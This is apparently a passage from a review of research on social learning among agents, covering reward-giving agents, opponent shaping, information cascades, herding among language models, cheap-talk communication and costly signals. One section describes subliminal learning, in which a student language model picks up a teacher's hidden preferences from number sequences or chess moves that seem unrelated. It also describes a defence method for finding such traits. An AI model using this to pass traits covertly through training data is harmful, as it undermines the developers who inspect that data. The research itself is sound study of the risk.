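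A learner that reads feedback as evidence can estimate what the teacher values beyond the actions the teacher has judged. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a game where a learner collected coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. The teacher sent chat messages after each round. Across 104 pairs of people, teachers judged what the learner had just done, with messages such as "good job", in 63 per cent of rounds and described which objects were valuable in 34 per cent.

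Sumers and colleagues then built three programs to take the learner's place. The programs treat how positive a message is as a noisy measure of the total value of whatever it refers to. If a robot collects two blue squares and a yellow circle and the teacher says "good job", the robot can conclude only that the three are probably worth something together. If the teacher then complains after the robot collects only yellow circles, the robot can infer that the blue squares were the valuable part. It can use this in a new layout the teacher has never commented on, whereas a habit of repeating the praised route might not transfer. All three programs learned from new human teachers. The best one, which made extra assumptions about how people usually give feedback, did nearly as well as human learners, even though the humans also saw their scores.

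People may try to convey information through rewards partly because a reward button gives them no other way to explain themselves. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots learning and asked how they would help. Besides praise and punishment, people proposed corrections, facts about the room, demonstrations and deliberately leaving the robot alone. A teacher who could give only a single number would have to express all of these through it. The study was exploratory, and its participants did not teach a robot themselves.

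### Agents that learn to pay one another

Artificial agents can also learn to reward others for their own benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In its smallest version, one of two agents has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. The one that leaves earns 10 points, while the one at the lever loses 1. Agents that learn independently from their own rewards avoid the lever and never earn anything. If the agent at the door gives its partner 2 points for pulling the lever, the partner comes out 1 point ahead and the giver keeps 8.

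One way to let agents reward each other is to add a "give reward" action to their ordinary moves. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which this improved cooperation during some phases of training. They argue that it makes learning hard, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what happens later in the same episode. Giving a reward immediately reduces the giver's own reward, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from what it received. That may take many episodes, so the benefit comes too late to be credited to the action.

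In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate rule for giving rewards to other agents. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using all the reward they received, including rewards from other agents. The agents then play a second episode. Each giver adjusts its reward-giving rule to increase the reward it gets from the environment in the second episode, minus the reward it gave to others in the first.

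Suppose the partner pulls the lever with probability 0.2, and each learning step changes this probability by a tenth of the points it gains or loses by pulling. Without a reward from the other agent, the partner loses 1 point by pulling, so the probability falls to 0.1. If the other agent gives it 2 points for pulling, the partner gains 1 point, and the probability rises to 0.3. If the giver goes to the door only when its partner has pulled the lever, its expected reward in the next episode is then 3 points instead of 1. The giver gives up 0.4 points on average for this. It can calculate the effect of giving the reward with the chain rule, much as a speaker does when gradients pass through a message channel, but here the gradient passes through the partner's learning step.

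LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and divided the work almost optimally in a larger game called Cleanup. Yang and colleagues also analysed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent always gets 1 point more by defecting, so cooperation becomes the better choice if the other agent rewards it with more than 1 point. If the other agent also gave half a point for defecting, it would have to give more than 1.5 for cooperating. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents that calculate their gradients exactly end up cooperating, and that the rewards they give for defection shrink along the way.

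The recipient's learning rule uses only its total reward, so it doesn't need to know who rewarded it or why. If its partner stopped rewarding it while it was still learning, it would gradually return to defecting. A more sophisticated recipient could infer from the rewards that its partner benefits from the door being open, but LIO does not depend on this inference.

### Shaping how another agent learns

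LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how it will affect another agent's next learning step. An agent can also do this through its ordinary moves, as in a method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its expected reward J₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's policy θ₂ as fixed. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a LOLA agent instead tries to increase

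J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make. This change depends on θ₁, because the other agent learns from rewards that the first agent's moves help to determine.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose Ann cooperates with probability 0.9 if Bob cooperated in the previous round and 0.4 if he defected. By cooperating, Bob gives up 1 point now but raises the probability that Ann cooperates in the next round by 0.5. Her cooperation is worth 3 points to him whatever he does in that round, so he gains 1.5 points on average, ignoring discounting, and his learning moves him towards cooperation. If Ann cooperated equally often whatever he did, he would learn to defect. If Ann treats Bob's policy as fixed, she ignores her effect on his learning, whereas a LOLA agent in her place has a reason to make its cooperation depend on his.

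Bob can learn to cooperate without learning any fact that Ann knows and he doesn't. Her moves depend only on his own previous move and chance. They contain evidence about her policy, but he doesn't need to use it, because he can try both actions and keep the one that earns more reward. In the warehouse, if the scout gives the follower 2 points for every drive north, the follower will soon drive north every morning. The points change the follower's behaviour but carry no information about where the truck is.

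Shaping through moves also restricts the shaper, since Ann has to cooperate and defect in a pattern that teaches Bob. LIO leaves an agent's own policy free because it influences others through separate rewards. It also waits until the recipients have learned, whereas LOLA predicts their learning step. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, LIO outperformed opponent-shaping agents that acted through their policies, including LOLA agents with an extra action for giving rewards.

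Both methods need a model of how the other agent learns. The basic version of LIO assumes perfect knowledge of the others' policies and gradients, although Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them. If the model is wrong, the agent may reward the wrong behavior, much as Ho and colleagues' participants rewarded dogs for walking in circles.

### Punishments that others can see

A reward or punishment can also inform agents that did not receive it. It cannot reinforce them directly, so anything they learn from it comes from observation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn this way.

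They note that most methods that reliably produce cooperation in such problems either make all rewards public or let agents redistribute them, citing a 2020 paper by Lupu and Precup for the latter. Companies may not want to reveal what their agents are rewarded for, and people cannot publish their own rewards. But a human driver and a self-driving car can both honk at a bad driver, and others can hear the honk.

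In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent shows disapproval by zapping another with a beam. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, all the agents receive a record of who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher had seen and whether it fired. If it didn't fire, the record counts as approval.

Suppose warehouse robots can zap one another, and a new robot reads the log. Robots zapped a neighbour parked in an aisle on 30 of 40 occasions, but a neighbour parked by the wall on only 3 of 60. The new robot can conclude that the group disapproves of parking in aisles, even though it has never been zapped itself. The log could also mislead it, because a robot that was too busy to zap would count as approving.

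In Vinitsky and colleagues' model, each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. If a few agents happen to punish one behaviour more than another early in training, the others learn the pattern and join in, which adds more records of the same kind. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The urn learners in the Lewis game turned an accidental correlation into a code in a similar way.

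In two games where agents were tempted to leave the work to others, the resulting norms reduced free-riding and led the agents to all cooperate in the same way, so they earned more on average. But a group may not settle on the best norm because, as with other conventions, early accidents can decide which one it adopts.

Unlike drivers, the agents also have the advantage of all knowing which events count as punishment. A driver may honk to warn another of danger, but the other may still feel punished and change how they drive. Anyone who logged that honk as disapproval would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

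## What do learners take from watching others' choices and results?

Agents also learn by watching others who aren't rewarding, punishing or signalling to anyone. How much they learn depends on whether they see only the others' choices or also the results. If a warehouse robot sees another robot drive to the north bay, it learns something about what that robot believed. If it also sees whether the other robot found a parcel there, it learns about the bay itself, even if the other robot was guessing.

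### Information cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied people who see others' choices but not the results. In a warehouse version of their model, a truck stands all day at the north or the south bay, with equal probability. Robots set out one at a time, each with a camera that indicates the correct bay two times in three. Each robot can see which way every earlier robot went, but not their camera images or whether they found the truck. If both bays seem equally likely, the robot picks one at random.

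The first robot goes the way its camera image indicates, so the second can infer from the first's choice what that image showed. If the second robot's own image agrees, it goes the same way. If not, the two images cancel out and it chooses between the two directions at random.

Suppose the truck is north. The first robot goes north with probability 2/3. If it does, the second also goes north if its camera is right, or if its camera is wrong and the coin lands on north. The probability of this is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so the chance that both go north is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. The chance that both go south is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. They go different ways in the remaining 2/9 of cases.

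If the first two robots both went north, the third gives the north bay a probability of 5/7 before it looks at its own image, because two matching choices are right five times for every two times they are wrong. An image that indicates south only lowers this to 5/9, so the third robot drives north whatever its camera shows. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which an agent does best to act on others' choices and ignore its private information.

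The fourth robot knows that the third would have gone north with either image, so it learns nothing from the third robot's choice. Its belief before looking at its own image is still 5/7. It makes the same decision as the third, and so does every robot after it, so a thousand robots driving north are no better evidence than the first two. *Steering the Herd* (2025) notes that in models of this kind, a choice reveals the agent's private information only while the public belief lies between 1 − q and q, where q is the accuracy of that information. Here the limits are 1/3 and 2/3, and 5/7 is just outside them.

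If the first two robots choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. This repeats with each new pair until both robots in a pair agree. The eventual chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 2/7, and later robots are right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a robot that relies on its own camera. Three robots that showed one another their images and took a majority vote would be right 74 per cent of the time, more often than the thousandth robot in the queue. If every robot could see all the earlier images, later robots would become almost certain of the right bay.

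The robots lose this information because no robot has a reason to consider the ones behind it. When the second robot is undecided, it could follow its camera instead of tossing a coin, without doing any worse itself. If all undecided robots did this, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a related case in which an agent that overrates its own information helps everyone after it, because its choice reveals more.

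Better information can also make the group worse off. If the first robot's camera were slightly more accurate than the others, the second robot would copy the first robot's choice even when its own image pointed to a different one, and so would all the rest. They would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. Suppose a thousand robots have driven north, and then someone publishes one more camera image, which indicates south. The public belief falls from 5/7 to 5/9, and the next robot whose own camera indicates south will go south.

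These results depend on the robots having only two options. According to the 2021 survey, cascades do not occur when every change in an agent's private information changes its action at least slightly. If the robots could stop anywhere between the two bays and earned more for stopping closer to the truck, each robot's position might show how confident it was.

### Herding among language models

Large language models increasingly see one another's answers before giving their own. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that if such agents follow a Bayesian protocol much like the robots' reasoning, they end up in a cascade after a finite number of steps. Without such a protocol, researchers need experiments to find out how the agents respond to one another.

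Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, asked a model multiple-choice questions and then showed it an answer that supposedly came from a peer. On average, the model changed its answer 48 per cent of the time when the peer's answer was the one it had ranked second, and 29 per cent of the time when it was the one it had ranked last. The rate varied widely with the type of question. When shown its second-ranked answer, the model changed its answer 9 per cent of the time on one set of science questions and 69 per cent of the time on one set of opinion questions.

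The model was most likely to switch to the peer's answer when it had little confidence in its own. That is reasonable if the peer has information the model lacks, but the experimenters had picked the peer's answer from the model's own ranking, so it added no new information. On some sets of factual questions, accuracy fell significantly.

Cho and colleagues also varied how they presented the views of several peers. The model switched more often when it saw the peers' reasons, and when it saw the peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed. A Bayesian observer would ignore these differences in presentation unless the order or the reasons were informative.

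In these tests, the experimenters supplied the peers' answers. A cascade can develop only if each agent's choice becomes evidence for the next agent. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, created this feedback with 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend.

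For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents made these choices independently. Another 16 groups of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song had received in their own group. Half of these groups saw the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other half saw the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

With every model, visible counts moved the recommendations away from those of the independent group. Groups that started the same way ended up with different favourites. For all 13 models under strong influence, and for 12 under weak influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent group did.

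Hashemi and colleagues compared the models with people in a 2006 experiment on downloading unfamiliar songs. Under weak influence, the models' recommendations diverged from the independent ones about nine times as far, on average, as people's downloads did, and under strong influence about four times as far. Models designed to reason before answering were less susceptible than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. The researchers also report that the models' cascades corrected themselves less than people's did. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs, while the models read the lyrics of different ones.

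Popularity could also affect these agents without informing them. Agents could recommend only the songs they had selected, so a song near the bottom of a long list might fail only because few agents opened it. All the agents in a group were also copies of one model, so their judgements probably shared some errors. That would make a high count weaker evidence than the same count from people who had judged independently.

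### When results are visible

In the queue of robots, one visible result would end a wrong cascade. If the first robot went north and the others could see that it found no truck, they would all know to go south. But an agent has to try an option before others can see its result, and each may prefer to let another go first. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation.

Suppose two robots have three mornings left. The old bay gives each robot that visits it 1 point every morning. A new bay is either good, in which case it gives each visitor 3 points every morning, or always empty. The robots think it is good with probability 1/4. A robot that tries the new bay on the first morning gets 0.75 points on average, 0.25 less than at the old bay. If the new bay proves to be good, a robot can earn 2 extra points on each remaining morning. Because the probability of this is 1/4, the average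 gain is 0.5 points per remaining morning.

A robot on its own would therefore gain 0.75 points by trying the new bay on the first morning. With two robots, much depends on what they can see. The table shows how much one robot gains on average, compared with staying at the old bay throughout, if the other tries the new bay on the first morning:

| First morning | Results visible | Only choices visible |
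|---|---|---|
| Also tries the new bay | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Stays at the old bay and watches | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When results are visible, the robot that waits learns as much as the one that tries, without risking a loss on the test. Each robot therefore does better if the other goes first. If the new bay were good with probability 1/8, a robot that tested it would lose 0.625 points on average and gain only 0.5 later. Neither robot would try the bay, even though both could use the result of a single test, which would gain the pair 0.375 points in total.

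If the robots see only each other's choices, the waiting robot learns nothing from the first morning, since the other robot chose the new bay before knowing what was there. On the second morning, it can see whether the other robot goes back. A return shows that the bay is good, but the waiting robot can use this only on the third morning. If the probability that the bay is good is 1/4, waiting is now worth less than trying, so both robots try the bay on the first morning. Hiding the results removes the incentive to wait, but both robots test the bay when one test would have been enough. Together they gain 1.5 points, compared with 1.75 if one tried the bay and the other could see the result.

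Seeing another agent's results also has an advantage that watching any number of its choices can't provide, because a result does not depend on what the agent believed. But a result gives information only about the option the agent chose. If both robots stay at the old bay, even perfect records of their rewards won't show whether the new bay was better.

### Reinforcement learners that watch experts

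Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learners mostly failed to learn from experts in the same environment. These learners were model-free, meaning they learn what to do without learning to predict how the environment will change. Learning from an expert should be easier than the joint exploration problem, in which both agents have to change, because the expert's behaviour is a cue and only the learner has to change to use it.

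Ndousse and colleagues got agents to learn from experts by constraining the training environment and adding an auxiliary loss that trained the agents to predict their environment. The loss may help because the expert is part of that environment, so the agent has a reason to track the expert even before copying it earns any reward.

The resulting agents learned complex skills that agents trained alone did not discover. They could also adapt to new environments by following the experts there. Agents trained with model-free learning or by imitation failed these transfer tests, possibly because they had learned a route rather than when an expert was worth following.

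An agent that depends on experts may be helpless without them. Ndousse and colleagues therefore mixed social and solo training. The resulting agents could use their skills alone and outperformed agents that had always trained alone. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) argue in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* that social learning has been difficult to study because of a lack of open-ended environments with several agents. They built one in which self-interested agents can pursue separate goals, share tools and learn from experts.

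### Learning from a learner

An observer can also learn about an agent's goal while the agent is still bad at its task, because the direction in which it improves can reveal far more than its mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a setting from earlier work, called learning from a learner, in which an observer watches an agent's policy change and tries to infer the reward that explains the changes.

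Suppose a new robot starts by choosing the north and south bays equally often. An observer who saw only this policy might think the robot had no preference. After one learning step, however, the robot goes north 55 per cent of the time. A simple gradient learner stores its preference for north as a number θ, the logarithm of the odds that it goes north, and changes it by

Δθ = α × p × (1 − p) × (r_north − r_south)

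where α is the learning rate, p is the probability of going north, and r_north and r_south are the average rewards at the two bays. Going from 50 to 55 per cent raises θ from 0 to about 0.2. If α is 0.4, the observer can conclude that the robot earns about 2 points more in the north. A fully trained robot that always went north would reveal only that it preferred north, and not by how much. Even the learning step reveals only the difference, because adding the same amount to both rewards would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged.

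This inference requires the observer to know how the agent learns. If the observer assumed α was 0.2, it would infer a difference of 4 points from the same change. The observer in the 2020 paper can also see the parameters of each successive policy, which others working with a robot would not normally be able to do.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) removes this second requirement. Its observer estimates the agent's policy from states and actions alone, although it still assumes that the learning rate is known and small. Estimating a changing policy takes a lot of data. To detect a change from 50 to 55 per cent with reasonable confidence, the warehouse observer would need to see about 800 choices before the learning step and 800 after it. An agent that updated its policy every morning would have changed it many times by then.

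### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. In the earlier examples, the behaviour had some visible connection with what the observers learned from it.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. After removing any text that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, they trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. Students trained this way often named the teacher's animal when asked for their favourite. A control group of students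 trained on numbers from a model without the added preference.

In one extension with politicians instead of animals, students based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent in the control group. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, which could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

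The effect also varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that preferred those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with either.

A student can pick up its teacher's love of pandas without working out that the teacher has it, because training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's numbers more probable, and those parameters also affect its other answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original theory: if the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, imitating any of the teacher's outputs tends to move it towards the teacher in general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces much of the change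 to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing this direction from a trained student suppressed the preference, and adding it to an untrained model produced the preference.

Researchers disagree about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. In one case, students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when given none. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers.

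However, Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. So LoRA is not necessary in every model, but Nief and colleagues' results still show that the effect can depend heavily on the details of training.

The effect in Tang and colleagues' study also appeared when students did not start as copies of their teachers, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of training runs gave the student a stronger preference than any control student had, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

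Preferences passed between different models more consistently when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word than when it learned from text the teacher had written. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include probabilities for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the training objective in one such set-up, much less of the preference passed to the student.

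It is not always clear whether the numbers count as cues or signals. Van der Weijden and colleagues instructed the teacher to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal, which could count as asking it to signal. Tang and colleagues gave their number-writing teachers no such instruction. Those teachers had acquired their preferences through training, and their numbers carried the preferences as a by-product, which makes the numbers a cue.

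Someone who suspects a hidden trait may not know which trait to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which reports subliminal learning in seven further tasks, proposes a way to search for the trait. The method trains copies of a model on several different datasets from the same teacher and looks for a change that all the copies' parameters share. Because the datasets differ in content, a shared change may come from the teacher's trait.

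## Do agents with partly opposed interests still inform each other?

An agent that benefits when others hold certain beliefs has a reason to distort what it tells them. Suppose the truck can stop anywhere along a loading dock 100 metres long, with every position equally likely. The scout sees where it stops and radios a message to the follower, which then drives to a spot on the dock. The follower wants to stop where the truck is, but the scout wants the follower to stop 10 metres closer to the exit. Both robots want the follower near the truck, but they never agree on the best spot.

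The scout's messages are cheap talk, which means that they cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed games of this kind, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose action affects them both. In the standard example, each player loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the action that player would like best:

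follower's payoff = −(a − θ)²

scout's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

Here θ is the truck's position, a is the spot where the follower stops, and b is the bias, the distance between the sender's and receiver's preferred responses. On this dock b is 10 metres, or 0.1 if the dock's length is set to 1.

### Why exact reports fail

If the truck is at 50 metres and the follower believes every report, the scout does best to report 60. A follower that has learned this will subtract 10 metres, which gives the scout a reason to add 20. Exact reports therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however small the bias.

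Crawford and Sobel showed that at equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but gave a corrected proof of the theorem.

On this dock, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 30 metres. The follower drives to 15 metres when it hears "low" and to 65 when it hears "high", the midpoints of the intervals. If the truck is at exactly 30 metres, the scout wants the follower at 40, which is 25 metres from either midpoint. If the truck is at 20, the scout wants the follower at 30. "Low" would leave the follower 15 metres short, but "high", the only way to exaggerate, would send it 35 metres too far, so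 the scout truthfully reports "low".

The scout is indifferent at a border only if the upper interval is 4b, or 40 metres, wider than the lower one. Three intervals would need widths of w, w + 40 and w + 80, which add up to more than 100 metres even if w is zero. Up to three intervals fit with a bias of 5 metres, and up to seven with a bias of 1 metre. With a bias of 25 metres or more, only babbling is possible.

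Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias. When the scout babbles, the follower drives to the middle of the dock and loses 833 points on average, at one point per square metre of squared error. The two-interval code, which carries about 0.88 bits, reduces this loss to about 308. The scout loses 100 points more than the follower in both cases, so it also prefers the two-interval code. The scout's temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off, because it would lose only 100 points if the follower could rely on exact reports.

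### Two Q-learners

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested whether simple learners reach these equilibria. They report that earlier experiments with neural networks that had conflicting interests gave mostly negative results, citing a 2018 study of negotiating agents by Cao and co-authors. They describe a 2021 study by Noukhovitch and co-authors as an important exception, because its neural networks communicated despite a bias. However, that game took place on a circle and its equilibria are not known, so there is no theoretical benchmark for the result.

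Condorelli and Furlan used the original game with six positions, equivalent to 20 metres apart on the dock, and eleven spots where the receiver could stop. The sender and receiver were separate Q-learners. The sender learned which message to send at each position, and the receiver learned where to stop after each message. Their exploration rates decayed towards zero. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, from 0 to half the length of the dock.

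Most pairs ended at an equilibrium or very near one. Even at the levels of bias where they did worst, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response, while the receiver loses about 0.117 under babbling (both in units where the dock's length is 1). The messages carried less information as the bias grew, and the pairs did better than babbling wherever a more informative equilibrium existed.

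With only six positions, exact reports can be an equilibrium if the bias is small. With a bias of 8 metres, a truthful scout leaves the follower 8 metres short of where the scout wants it, but naming the next position would send the follower 12 metres too far. Yet the learners reported exact positions only when the bias was close to zero. As the bias rose towards 10 metres, their codes became coarser, perhaps because the scout had less to lose by exaggerating. Between 10 and 30 metres, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Above 30 metres, babbling is the only equilibrium, because the scout would exaggerate even when the truck was at the first position.

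Changing the number of messages, the number of positions or the shape of the payoffs did not change the general pattern, and reducing exploration more slowly brought the pairs closer to the best equilibrium. When low positions were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan suspect that the receiver had several equally good responses to choose from, but say they have no convincing explanation.

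Competitors can also use ordinary actions as a code. Condorelli and Furlan mention research suggesting that bidders in some US spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids to show which licences they wanted, so that they could avoid competing for the same ones. The bidders' interests were partly opposed, but they all wanted to pay less. Condorelli and Furlan expect that sophisticated pricing or bidding algorithms could learn to do the same.

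### A receiver that knows the code

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a setting in which only the sender learns. Their motivating example is a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. The receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often it experiments, and always makes the best response to it, but does not try to influence what the sender learns next.

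With no bias, babbling breaks down much as it did for the urn learners in the Lewis game, because accidental correlations between positions and messages bring higher rewards and so tend to grow.

Calvano and colleagues proved that any code the sender settles on secures a minimum share of the surplus, which is the gain in payoff from replacing babbling with exact reports. In their baseline with 21 positions, this minimum is 98 per cent. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final codes secured between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the surplus.

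A code that just reaches the minimum is fairly coarse. If the 21 positions are 5 metres apart, the scout reports 45, 50 and 55 metres exactly. On each side of these, it uses one message for the nearest two positions, another for the next three and a third for the last four. The follower still ends up close to the truck, which is why the loss is so small. The code therefore achieves 98 per cent of the surplus while carrying only about 3.0 of the 4.4 bits needed to identify the position.

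### How exploration weakens trust

Because of exploration, the sender in these simulations never learned to report every position exactly, even when runs started from exact reports and there was no conflict of interest. Suppose the scout names the true position nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the 21 messages at random. The follower cannot tell a random message from a deliberate one. When it hears "0 metres", there is a 0.9 probability that the message is deliberate. If the message is random, the truck is at 50 metres on average. The follower's best response is therefore to drive to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 metres.

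Suppose the truck is at 5 metres. If the scout says so, the follower drives to 9.5 metres. If the scout says "0 metres", the follower drives to 5 metres, which is exactly right. The scout therefore learns to exaggerate, even though both want the same thing. As the scout uses the extreme messages for more positions, the follower moves its responses further towards the middle, which gives the scout a reason to exaggerate for still more positions. The resulting code lumps together positions near the ends of the dock.

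The sender experimented much more at the start of the simulations than at the end, when it did so only about once in a thousand messages. The coarse code it learned early on was still an equilibrium later. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the early randomness very slowly, the sender nearly always abandoned the coarse code and learned to report exactly.

### Biased senders that never settle

Calvano and colleagues proved that a sender cannot settle on any equilibrium if its bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring positions. Suppose the scout and the follower use the two-interval code from the dock, and the scout has a third message that it sends only by accident. Accidents are equally likely wherever the truck is, so the follower treats this message as uninformative and drives to 50 metres. If the truck is at 40, the scout wants the follower at exactly 50, but "high" would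 send it to 65. The scout therefore starts using the spare message for trucks near 40 metres, and the old code breaks down.

A code that used the spare messages by spreading several over one interval would not last either. If the scout sent one of them slightly more often at the upper end of the interval, the follower would respond to it differently from the others, and learning would widen that difference.

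The simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, all ended in cycles. The sender used one message for a group of positions at the top of the range. Below that group, its messages identified positions almost exactly at any moment, but their meanings kept changing. At each position the sender learned to send the message for a higher one, which left the lowest message unused. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative, so the sender began to use it for positions near the middle, and the cycle continued.

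Both players earned more on average than at the best equilibrium of the ordinary game. At an equilibrium, the sender must be unable to gain by exaggerating, which is possible only with a coarse code. In the cycles, the sender can always gain by exaggerating more, but it learns each exaggeration gradually, and the receiver corrects for it at once.

That advantage depends heavily on how fast the receiver learns. Calvano and colleagues extended their proofs to a receiver that learns, provided it learns faster than the sender. They suggest, but did not test, that with a slower receiver the cycles could collapse into babbling. Reducing randomness slowly helped when interests were aligned but made the biased sender worse off.

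### Why the two studies differ

Condorelli and Furlan's biased learners settled down, while Calvano and colleagues proved that theirs could not. The set-ups differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | learns from its own rewards | best-responds to the sender's current policy |
| Receiver's choices | 11 fixed spots | any point |
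| Exploration | fades to zero | continues at a low rate |
| Outcome with bias | usually an equilibrium | cycles |

The most important difference is probably how the models treat unused messages. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the sender eventually stops sending them even by accident. The receiver's response to them then stops changing, and the sender no longer finds out whether it could gain from using them. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender keeps trying every message, and the receiver has a well-founded response to even the rarest, so the temptation at 40 metres never goes away. A receiver with only 11 spots to choose from may also keep the same choice when the sender's code shifts slightly, which would stop small shifts from growing.

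Condorelli and Furlan counted a run as settled once both policies had barely changed for 10,000 rounds. Learning had stopped by then, but the code might not survive if exploration resumed. Running their learners with a small permanent rate of exploration would test this directly.

### Costly signals

When free messages are not credible, an agent may be able to inform others through a costly signal, an action that costs some kinds of sender more than others. The economist Michael Spence's example is schooling. Suppose employers pay 1 extra to workers they believe are able. A unit of schooling teaches nothing useful and costs able workers 1 and other workers 2.

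If employers pay extra only to workers with at least e units of schooling, an able worker gains 1 − e by studying for e units, and any other worker would gain 1 − 2e. When e is between 0.5 and 1, only the able workers study, so employers can tell the two kinds apart. Below 0.5 the others would study too, and above 1 nobody would.

Employers learn the same thing from every level in this range, but able workers keep different amounts. At 0.5 an able worker keeps half of the extra pay, and at 0.9 only a tenth. If more than half of all workers are able, even the lowest level leaves everybody with less than they would have if nobody studied and employers paid all workers the average.

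Some signals reduce the sender's payoff too little to fully distinguish one type of sender from another. In Shea and colleagues' mating game, for example, a third of the low-quality males bluff. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports that people in a laboratory experiment by Rubin and co-authors also developed partly informative signals when their interests conflicted. However, the experiment did not establish whether the signals stayed honest because sending them reduced the sender's payoff.

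### Must agents share interests or face different costs?

*Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents can communicate only if they share interests or if a signal is harder for some senders to produce than for others. If gazelles could send a cheetah messages, every gazelle would claim to be too fast to catch, so the cheetah would ignore them all. A high leap can inform the cheetah because a weak gazelle cannot manage it.

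The essay also notes that honest senders need not give anything up, as long as departing from the convention leaves a sender worse off, for example through punishment. The players in the repeated bandit game relied on this principle. Their punishments were meant to deter cheating and harmed no one while everyone cooperated. However, punishing a lie requires someone who can detect it.

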